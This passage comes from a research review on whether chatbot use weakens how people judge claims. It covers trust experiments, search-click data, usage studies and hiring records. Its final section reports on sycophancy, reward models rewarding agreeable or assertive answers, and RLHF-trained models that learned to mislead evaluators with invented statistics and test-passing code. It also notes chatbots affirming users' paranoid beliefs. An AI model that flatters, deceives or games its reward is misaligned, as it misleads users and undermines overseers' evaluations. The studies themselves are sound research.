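These averages favor the explanation that the threshold stayed the same, but they aren't conclusive. People rated their confidence after responding, and committing to an answer may have made them surer of it. A better design would ask everyone for a best guess and a confidence rating, then let them choose whether to submit the guess for money. Researchers could then find the confidence level at which each person starts submitting. If people with AI submit guesses they rate at 40 while people without AI withhold those guesses, AI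 has lowered the threshold. But if both groups start submitting at 50, the threshold is the same, and people with AI simply have more guesses above it. Marcoccia and colleagues cite Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith (1996), who found that people do use such a cutoff and raise it when errors carry a larger penalty.

The experiments also needed a group that got the same wrong answers from a person or a website. Without one, we can't tell whether people trust AI in particular or would accept any confident answer to a question they can't answer themselves. Research on advice gives some reason to expect that people would accept wrong answers less readily from a person than from AI, since they typically move only about a third of the way toward another person's estimate. But people in those studies usually already have their own estimate, which may make them less willing to change their answer.

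To test whether anyone's standard had changed in a lasting way, the researchers would have had to take the AI away and ask new questions. Those questions would also have had to involve reasons, because a sentence about a turtle's color contains no argument to judge.

### Following wrong answers on reasoning problems

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested for cognitive surrender, their term for when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The experiments used problems that people can check on their own. Shaw and Nave contrast cognitive surrender with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task, for example to a calculator, but still directs the thinking.

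The problems came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven problems alone, and 238 others could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some problems and a tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. People working alone got 46 percent right. Those with the chatbot got 71 percent right on the problems it was told to answer correctly and 32 percent on the others. They were also more confident than people working alone (77 against 65 on a 100-point scale), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

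Shaw and Nave's participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its right answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. Their score on the signal detection measure c was about −1.1, where negative scores mean that someone leans toward accepting advice. Berger and colleagues found the opposite tendency in their older datasets, with a score of 0.63, but they looked at cases where people had already given an answer that differed from the AI's. Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the chatbot before thinking about the problem, and they chose when to ask, probably when they most wanted help.

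Shaw and Nave counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and accepted a wrong answer. Across their three experiments, this happened in 73 percent of the cases where the chatbot was wrong. But the count includes people who thought about the explanation and found it convincing. It also includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, since the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first. The drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent is better evidence, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. It shows that the chatbot caused additional mistakes, but not that people stopped thinking.

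A 30-second time limit per problem made people less accurate, but those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72 and 75 percent). People who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed effortful thinking, did better when the chatbot was wrong.

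Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system that is usually right can be the best policy. But in the first two experiments, nobody told participants whether their answers were right, so they could judge the chatbot's reliability only by solving the problems themselves.

### Errors that remain without the AI

In Shaw and Nave's second and third experiments, people had to solve one problem, at a random point in the test, without the chatbot. Among people with no time limit and no payment, 47 percent got this problem right in the second experiment and 42 percent in the third, close to the 46 percent for people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. The samples differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that a few minutes of chatbot use made people worse at reasoning alone.

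Vicente and Matute found in 2023 that a simulated AI led people to misclassify medical images, and that the errors continued after its help ended. Each image showed a mixture of dark and light cells, and for half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive for a disease. The AI classified 50 of the 60 samples correctly but wrongly called the other ten positive, although only 40 percent of their cells were dark. In the first experiment, people with its help misclassified 2.2 of those ten on average, compared with 0.7 for people working alone.

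Vicente and Matute reported that in the next experiment, only the people who had used the AI kept making its errors once everyone worked without help. This resembles a change of threshold. The instructions set the line between negative and positive at 50 percent dark cells, but the AI's advice fitted a line between 30 and 40 percent. Some participants continued to judge as if the line were there, even though they had learned the correct rule minutes earlier and could see the cells for themselves.

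They may have kept the AI's rule because they had seen it applied dozens of times to similar samples. A chatbot user sees more varied answers, so it is less clear what general rule they would learn.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a similar effect across several kinds of judgment in experiments with 1,401 people. Participants became more biased after interacting with biased AI systems, and more so than after interacting with other people, partly because the systems exaggerated biases already present in human judgments. Participants were often unaware of how much the AI had influenced them, which is another reason to doubt what users report about their own standards.

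The Debrief reported that participants were also less likely to go along with the AI's decisions when the researchers said the decisions came from another person, so they were influenced by both the label and the judgments themselves.

Experienced professionals can also change how they judge. Vicente and Matute describe a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which clinicians' decisions shifted after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues think the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and unintentionally begun to use them. Shaw and Nave cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who reported that doctors who used AI during endoscopies became worse at diagnosis without it. Losing skill is different from accepting weaker evidence, but it could lead to that if doctors who are less able to spot problems have to take more on trust.

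### Four weeks of checking the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people for four weeks, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and at the end. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot, which tried to persuade anyone who was wrong, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items without help.

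Discussing an item with the chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points. But when people judged new items alone just afterward, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

The items that people judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, are a better test of lasting change. Accuracy on these was 6.8 points lower after four weeks, but this could be chance, since the plausible range ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Rani and colleagues think the larger drop came at least partly from short-term dependence on the chatbot or from tiredness late in the session, and that people partly recovered between sessions. Conner-Simons leaves this out of *Your brain on AI*, an MIT article about the study, which reports that participants had become 15 percent worse at identifying fake news without AI by week four.

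The study had no comparison group that judged news for four weeks without a chatbot, so its results may reflect boredom or harder items later in the study. Of the 105 people who signed up, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, so those who remained may not be typical.

After chatbot use, accuracy fell on fake items but barely changed on real ones. If people had only lowered their threshold for believing the news, they would also have accepted more real items, which would have raised their accuracy on those. Instead, they seem to have become worse at telling real news from fake, at least for a few minutes.

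The conversations give mixed evidence about participants' vigilance. By the researchers' keyword count, participants' agreement with the chatbot rose from 20.9 to 28.5 percent over the four weeks, but they also questioned it slightly more in the last session than in the first. In written comments, about a quarter of participants went from doubting the chatbot to feeling that it had taught them something, although the group as a whole had not improved. Another 12 percent became more skeptical. One participant wrote that the chatbot had done the checking, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

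Three sessions of about 40 minutes add up to two hours, less than many people spend with chatbots in a week. Rani and colleagues call for studies longer than four weeks, which could show whether people recover when they stop using AI. None of the experiments above followed people for months or measured how they judged arguments before and after a long period of use, so they do not show whether such use changes people's standards of argument.

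### What makes people more discerning

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, 238 people earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had solved it. When they consulted the chatbot, they rejected 42 percent of its wrong answers and followed 92 percent of its right ones. The figures for people without payment or feedback were 20 percent and 88 percent.

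With payment and feedback, people were much better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones (the signal detection measure d′ was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 without them). They still leaned strongly toward accepting what it told them, with the bias measure c changing only from −1.0 to −0.8. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have rejected more right answers as well as more wrong ones. These scores are approximate because they combine everyone's decisions.

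Participants received payment and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Payment alone helped less with film questions, perhaps because effort doesn't help much if you haven't seen the film. With a reasoning problem, someone who has a reason to be careful can recheck the steps and find the chatbot's mistake. Most questions people ask chatbots probably fall between these two kinds, and users seldom find out within seconds whether the answer was right.

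Seeing errors can also make people too cautious. Shaw and Nave cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Using it less would be an improvement only if they still accepted its good advice.

The wording of a warning also matters. Vicente and Matute told some students that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time and others that it was right 80 percent of the time. Although the two statements mean the same thing, the students who read about errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the AI's bias. The general warning in their later experiments resembles the one many chatbots display, though someone who has seen it hundreds of times may no longer notice it.

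Glickman and Sharot found that interacting with accurate AI systems can also improve people's judgments, according to a statement by Glickman quoted in The Debrief. The process that leads people to absorb an AI's bias may therefore also help them learn from an accurate AI.

How a chatbot helps may matter as much as whether it is right. Rani and colleagues examined which chatbot tactics were associated with better detection of fake news. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse during the conversation but better on new fakes afterward (a correlation of 0.29). When it gave away the answer immediately, they tended to do worse at the start of sessions. The researchers compared many tactics and did not assign them at random, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. But earlier research they cite also found that people get better at spotting false news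 after lessons on common fallacies, which teach them how to judge an argument rather than which claims are false.

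## Signs of change in everyday use, institutions and surveys

The experiments lasted from a few minutes to four weeks, but many people have used chatbots for years. If that has changed how they judge arguments, the change might show in which links they open, what they say to chatbots, whom they hire and which papers they accept. Records of ordinary behavior cover far more people than an experiment can. But people choose whether to use AI and what to use it for, so differences between users and nonusers may have other causes.

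### Opening the sources

Since 2024, Google has shown an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on many of its results pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, recorded by software on their devices. When a results page had a summary, they clicked on a source cited in it in 1 percent of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to those pages, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary.

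The 1 percent figure may be a little low. The researchers counted only the first three links in each summary, and they collected the summaries in April, when some of the links may have changed.

The main confounder is what people were searching for. Google wrote a summary for 60 percent of searches that began with a question word but only 8 percent of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks when the clocks change can often read the answer on the results page, with or without AI. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalyzed the Pew data, adjusting for the length and form of each search and each person's usual habits. For short keyword searches, the odds of clicking on a result were still about half as high when a summary appeared. The difference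 was smaller for longer searches. The researchers couldn't adjust for what each searcher wanted, and they make no causal claim.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, dealt with this problem by randomly assigning about 1,000 Americans to groups that used a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For one group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the other results up, and over 95 percent of that group either noticed no change or weren't sure. When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 outside links per search, while people whose extension hid it clicked on 0.61. On searches without a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often. The summaries therefore caused the difference, and almost all of it came from summaries at the top of the page. In a later article for the website ProMarket, they add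 that links inside the summaries accounted for only about 8 percent of clicks.

AI summaries clearly make people open fewer sources, but that doesn't mean people check less. Before summaries, people mostly clicked on a link to get an answer, not to check one they already had. Agarwal and Sen's averages allow a rough test of how much people compared sources. People opened an outside link in 46 percent of searches with summaries hidden and 28 percent with summaries visible. In searches where they opened any, the averages work out at about 1.3 links with summaries hidden and 1.4 with them visible, so in most of those searches people opened a single page either way. Quattrociocchi and his colleagues contrast chatbots with search engines, which give users several documents to compare, but most searchers weren't comparing them. Someone who used to accept the first result and now accepts the summary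 may be applying the same standard to a different text.

Searches that end without a click aren't new either. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that as many as 68 percent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a visit to an outside website. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, about half of searches ended that way even when Google showed no summary.

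The experiment also gives some evidence against a lasting change. Google had been showing summaries for more than a year when the experiment began, yet people whose summaries were removed clicked on nearly as many links in those searches (0.61 per search) as in their other searches (0.66). They seem to have kept the habit of opening links and to have been responding to what was on the page.

The extension sent every search by a third group to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Those who stayed in this group clicked on outside links even less. But many people uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed may have been the ones who liked AI most.

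### Questioning work that looks finished

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) reports how often people visibly questioned Claude, the company's chatbot. An automated tool searched 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 kinds of behavior, including checking facts, pointing out missing context and asking Claude to explain its reasoning.

In about one conversation in eight, Claude produced something such as a document, program or interactive tool. People in these conversations were more likely to state their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and provide examples (13.4 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question Claude's reasoning (3.1 points).

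This is consistent with people accepting work more readily when it looks finished. Anthropic suggests that explanation and two others. Accuracy may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a screen layout, and people may check the work outside the chat by running the program or showing the draft to a colleague.

People questioned Claude's reasoning less when it produced something finished, and the length of the conversations doesn't explain this. People who worked with Claude to refine an answer were 5.6 times as likely to question its reasoning as people who didn't, perhaps partly because longer conversations give them more chances to do so. Refinement was more common when Claude produced something finished, so those conversations should have contained more questioning.

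The kind of task remains the main confounder. Anthropic could reduce it by giving some users a polished draft and others a plain version of the same draft, then comparing how many errors each group reports. The data also come from a single week, so they can't show whether people question Claude less than they used to. Anthropic plans to compare new users with experienced ones, but people who found Claude unreliable may have stopped using it, which would make the experienced users look more trusting.

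### Conversations that users approve of

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which Claude might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. The researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, had Claude models rate the risk in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 as absent, mild, moderate or severe. In a test set, over 95 percent of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard, because a mild rating and a moderate one count as agreement.

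A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software. In some of the severe cases, people suspected that relatives or government agencies were spying on them. Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED", and they treated each reply as further proof. Claude seldom made up the false belief and much more often agreed with something the person already thought.

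These users accepted agreement as evidence, which is a very weak standard. But the researchers couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's standards had changed. Someone who takes a chatbot's agreement as proof of a conspiracy may have taken a friend's agreement the same way before chatbots existed.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval was also above average when there were signs that the user had come to believe something false. It was well below average when there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude wrote and then regretting it. Users apparently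 rated harmful conversations highly unless they had noticed the harm, which fits Nguyen's point that people can't learn from errors they never discover.

This approval doesn't necessarily carry over into training. The researchers tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They designed 360 prompts to elicit this kind of behavior and used the reward model to select the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each. This didn't change the share of problematic answers much.

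Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risks rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift toward those topics can't fully explain the increase. People may have become more willing to let Claude judge for them. But Anthropic released new models at about that time, and the models' behavior may have changed instead of the users'.

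Another possible cause is a change in who rates conversations. As models get better at routine work, fewer people have failed code to complain about, so personal conversations make up a larger share of the ratings. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell these explanations apart.

### Words that spread into speech

ChatGPT's early versions used some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", much more than people did. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues asked whether people had started to say these words themselves. An updated version of the study covers 824,634 podcast episodes up to April 2026. The researchers kept only unscripted conversation, because ChatGPT might have written some of the scripts.

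The researchers estimated ChatGPT's effect on a word by comparing the word's frequency with that of a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT doesn't especially favor. They chose the weights so that the mix closely tracked the word in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the word then became more common than the mix predicted, they attributed the gap to ChatGPT.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44 percent more common than predicted between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT used most disproportionately, 28 became more common, although the increase was statistically clear for only 13. But in the last six months of the data, "delve" was 15 percent less common than predicted in science and technology podcasts, and 35 percent less common in a sample covering all topics.

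Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used the same word from a pair of synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and its synonym 23 percent. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

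People can therefore pick up habits from AI without realizing it and keep them after they stop using it, at least for a few minutes. Standards of judgment might change in the same way. But choosing to say "mug" doesn't require weighing evidence, and people lose nothing by copying because neither word is wrong. They also copy each other's words to a similar extent. Someone could adopt all the adjectives ChatGPT uses most and still demand good reasons for its claims.

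Some speakers probably began avoiding "delve" because they associated it with AI. OpenAI's later models used the word less. If people had only been hearing it less often, their own use should have returned to its earlier level, but it fell below that level.

The recordings don't show which speakers used ChatGPT, and a podcast host could have picked up "delve" from articles or guests. Researchers could use the same transcripts to measure whether speakers now give fewer reasons for their claims, name fewer sources or admit uncertainty less often, which would be more relevant to how people judge arguments.

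### What employers pay for

According to the signalling argument, good writing should count for less once anyone can produce it with little effort. Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested this in *Making Talk Cheap* using data from Freelancer, an online marketplace where workers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal similar to a brief cover letter. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024.

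They first measured how well each proposal fitted the job. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 2 on each of nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job post and understood the task. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and a proposal got zero on those five if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. The researchers rescaled the total to run from 0 to 18.

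They then estimated how much a higher score improved a worker's chance of being chosen over the other applicants for the same job, allowing for price, reputation on the site, country and how soon the worker responded. The model also estimated how much a lower price helped, so they could express the value of tailoring in dollars:

value of one point = effect of one extra point on hiring / effect of one dollar off the price

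Before ChatGPT, each point in a proposal's score was worth about $9.20 (0.0967 / 0.0105). In the last few months of the data, from late March 2024, it was worth about $3.30 (0.0340 / 0.0103). Scores varied more by then, so the value of a typical difference between proposals (one standard deviation) fell by a smaller percentage, from $25.67 to $14.85. The value of a typical difference in reputation rose from $27.96 to $46.24.

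Employers had therefore come to rely less on the proposal and more on the worker's record, and they had good reason to. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually tailored it better, and that effort predicted whether they would complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time, and after ChatGPT's release tailoring no longer predicted success. Employers were still willing to pay about $15 for a typical difference in tailoring, so they may not have finished adjusting.

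Employers could stop trusting polished writing and still choose worse workers, because they have nothing as informative as proposals used to be. Galdin and Silbert estimate that a worker's reputation and other visible characteristics reveal very little of the ability that proposals once revealed. When they modeled the pre-ChatGPT market without written proposals, the simulated employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

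The main confounder is a change in who applied. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, and the share from people who had never won a job on the site rose from about 13 to 21 percent. With more newcomers applying, employers might value a good record more even if they still trusted the proposals. Employers may also have started using ChatGPT for easy coding tasks and posting only harder ones, for which experience matters more.

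### Complex prose in scientific papers

In science, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change in what good writing indicates. The team studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online, usually before peer review. To find the ones written with AI, the team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and recorded how its word choices differed from those in the originals. They then looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

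The researchers measured complexity by the length of sentences and words, and treated a paper as better if a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published it by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have been published if they showed no sign of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a leading machine learning conference in 2024 showed the same reversal.

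Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-written language often disguises weak research. They measure quality by the verdicts of reviewers and editors, who weren't persuaded by complex AI-assisted prose. But these reviewers and editors may have recognized AI prose and marked it down regardless of the research, which would mean they had become stricter about a style they associated with AI. Alternatively, the papers may really have been weaker, and the reviewers may have judged the research as they always had.

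People who use AI for writing also differ from those who don't. The detection method is most likely to miss heavily edited AI text, so the papers it flags may come disproportionately from less careful authors. Some researchers also had more reason to use AI. Those with Asian names at Asian institutions, who are less likely to be native English speakers, posted 43 to 89 percent more papers after they started using it, depending on the archive. The increase was 24 to 46 percent for researchers with white-sounding names in English-speaking countries.

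Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer rely on good writing may turn to the author's reputation and institution. They didn't measure whether editors have done so, but employers on Freelancer made a similar shift. Relying on reputation and institution would disadvantage unknown researchers just as AI has made it easier for them to write in English.

The same study found that AI may widen the range of evidence that researchers see. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in 2023, people who reached preprints through Bing opened books and newer and less-cited papers more often, compared with people who came from Google. Authors who started using AI also cited newer papers. The Google summaries, by contrast, led people to open fewer pages, perhaps because most searchers need only an answer, while researchers need the papers themselves. However, authors may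 cite more varied work without reading it carefully.

### What people report about trust

Before their experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants how much they trusted AI-generated information online and how comfortable they were using AI tools to look for everyday information. On a scale of 1 to 5, answers averaged about 3.4 for trust and 3.6 for comfort. Yet when participants could see an AI summary, they opened no outside link in 72 percent of searches.

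Moderate trust in AI and frequent acceptance of its answers can be consistent. The survey covered AI information in general, while many searches concern small matters where a mistake does little harm. A person can reasonably distrust AI about medicine and still believe what it says about the length of a film. To learn about people's standards, researchers would need to name a topic and ask people what they did the last time AI gave them an answer about it.

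There was some evidence that the summaries replaced more clicks among people who said they were more comfortable with AI. People whose summaries had been hidden clicked on 60 percent more links in the affected searches, but afterward they gave about the same ratings as the control group for the quality of their results and how easily they had found information.

Self-reports could also miss a change in standards, as the study by Chen and colleagues suggested. Even a clear rise in reported trust from one year to the next would be hard to interpret, because more of the respondents may be enthusiasts, or they may have a different product in mind when asked about "AI".

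## Whether human ratings reward answers that only look right

Human ratings could be a poor guide for training even if chatbots haven't changed anyone's standards. Raters judge by cues, and a model that learns from their choices can get better at producing those cues without getting better at the task. Researchers have tested this by checking which cues sway raters and training models on human judgments to see what the models learn.

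### Assertive and long answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They gave several language models tasks such as summarizing news articles and writing how-to guides, along with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of paid workers marked the errors in each answer, and another scored its overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves to estimate how many errors they actually contained.

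The workers reported too few factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They marked more errors in the unsure answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer in the unsure ones, which tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Tone swayed the workers even though they were asked directly about accuracy, so asking raters to concentrate on accuracy may not be enough to prevent this.

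The overall scores depended little on accuracy. In an earlier round with 900 answers, the researchers estimated how much each of ten kinds of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), but good answers may sound more assertive. Answers from models instructed to sound unsure got the lowest scores, but that instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5 to 24 percent, which could explain much of the difference.

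Chen and colleagues found that raters also tend to prefer longer answers. Hosking and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kabir and colleagues in which people usually preferred human answers to programming questions, but chose ChatGPT's 39 percent of the time, even though 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team thought ChatGPT's wordy, chatty style was part of the reason people chose its answers.

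Reward models can learn this preference, and training can then exaggerate it. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment by Singhal and colleagues (2023) that used a reward model trained on upvotes from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. A language model trained against that reward model began to write long answers of lower quality.

### Agreeable answers

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected from paid workers. They had GPT-4 describe how the answers in 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the workers' choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the workers chose. But no feature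 changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favored truthful answers.

The researchers then wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. Crowdworkers, who couldn't look anything up, chose between an answer that corrected the user with an explanation and a convincing one that agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 showed a similar pattern, and for the hardest misconceptions it gave the agreeable answer the higher score 45 percent of the time.

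This test was severe because the researchers generated 4,096 agreeable answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model also scored the agreeable answer above a bare correction 95 percent of the time, but a bare correction isn't very helpful, so that figure partly reflects a reasonable preference for explanations. Ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy, since Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began.

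Agreement is sometimes warranted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with claims that deserve it from agreement with claims that don't. Its AI grader matched the majority of human labelers on 92 percent of 299 test items. The grader scored the answers in three sets of human comparisons, including one from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer.

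The table shows how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one, in percentage points. A negative number means they tended to prefer the less agreeable answer.

| Data | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers, as if they had written the request | 10.6 | 14.5 | 3.4 |
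| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | 8.6 | 14.2 | 23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 1.5 | 4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When the answers differed in this, raters picked the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in the first two sets and 52 percent in the third. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

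The Chatbot Arena result is the worrying one, because users there liked agreement most when someone made a moral claim that deserved a challenge, perhaps an excuse for treating a friend badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the task affects the result, since Arena users vote for the answer they personally like, while the Community Alignment annotators may have thought more about values. They also point out that agreement with valid claims could cause problems in training. A model trained on many examples of deserved agreement may learn that agreement in general earns a high score.

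### Training on hurried judgments

Wen and colleagues tested what training does with such preferences by training models and having people judge their answers. They measured whether an answer was correct (the true reward), how a person in a hurry judged it (the human reward), and how the automatic scorer used in training rated it (the training reward). They expected training to raise the training reward and the human reward without making the model more accurate.

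In the reading task, a model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained it with two reward models, a task-specific one that imitated people's judgments of such arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which option was correct. They earned $3 for a right decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

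The programming task used difficult problems, with an average of 34 tests per problem that a correct program must pass. In a pilot, evaluators had checked programs with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the training reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

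The table compares the evaluators' judgments of outputs from before and after training. The false positive rates cover only the questions the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | False positive rate before (%) | False positive rate after (%) | Evaluators' error rate before (%) | Evaluators' error rate after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
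| Reading, general | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 | 40.8 | 48.2 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 | 31.3 | 45.7 |

Approval rose although the models had barely become more accurate. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged their answers more than half the time.

The trained model was better at satisfying the evaluators' standards, which had not changed. The evaluators judged outputs from both versions of the model without knowing which was which. Depending on the setup, between 71 and 90 percent of them made more errors on the trained model's work, even though they spent at least as long on it.

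On the reading task, the later version invented authoritative-sounding statistics and argued consistently for one option, whereas the earlier version sometimes switched sides partway through. The later version's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One evaluator accepted a program that passed every test they wrote, though it passed only 27 percent of the full set. The earlier version's program for the same problem passed 58 percent of the full set, but the evaluator rejected it because it failed their first test.

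When the researchers trained models on the true reward instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from the flawed reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

### Errors in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) wanted to build on this experiment but found serious problems in its code. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they first reproduced the original pattern on the reading task, in which the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter as the answer about 98 percent of the time, whatever the question.

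The training program had cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the passage. A model trained this way can't earn a higher score by being right more often, so it can only learn to argue better.

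Chandna and colleagues corrected one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Training with the same kind of reward then made the model more truthful, raising its accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. In the original, accuracy had stayed at about 50 percent.

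They also tried the new model and prompt with the shortened passages and the reward model that couldn't see them. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. So the model or prompt must have mattered, as well as the missing text. But they didn't show people any of the new arguments, so they can't rule out that the arguments had become more convincing.

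Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products that learned from users' ratings. But they dispute that the experiment shows it happening under standard RLHF with paid annotators.

The original team replied that it had designed the reward to be weak, because people with little time can't check a long article for every answer. The team also said that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that nobody had told the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. But the paper doesn't mention the missing passages. The human evaluators also had three minutes with the passage, so the reward model was at a much greater disadvantage than they were.

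Evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the model was trained, and the re-examination didn't repeat or contradict that measurement. The result still shows that a model can become much more convincing to careful people when its score depends only on sounding right. But the experiment no longer shows that ordinary RLHF has this effect, and the rise from 41 to 65 percent is a poor guide to what happens in commercial training.

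The programming result is less certain. The training program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. But the reward came from two easy tests, not human ratings, so the result is better evidence about superficial checks than about RLHF.

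The corrected run suggests that ratings cause the most harm where neither raters nor reward models can check an answer, such as a summary of a report they don't have access to. This conclusion is based on one dataset and one setup, but it fits the earlier finding that crowdworkers had more trouble with harder misconceptions.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

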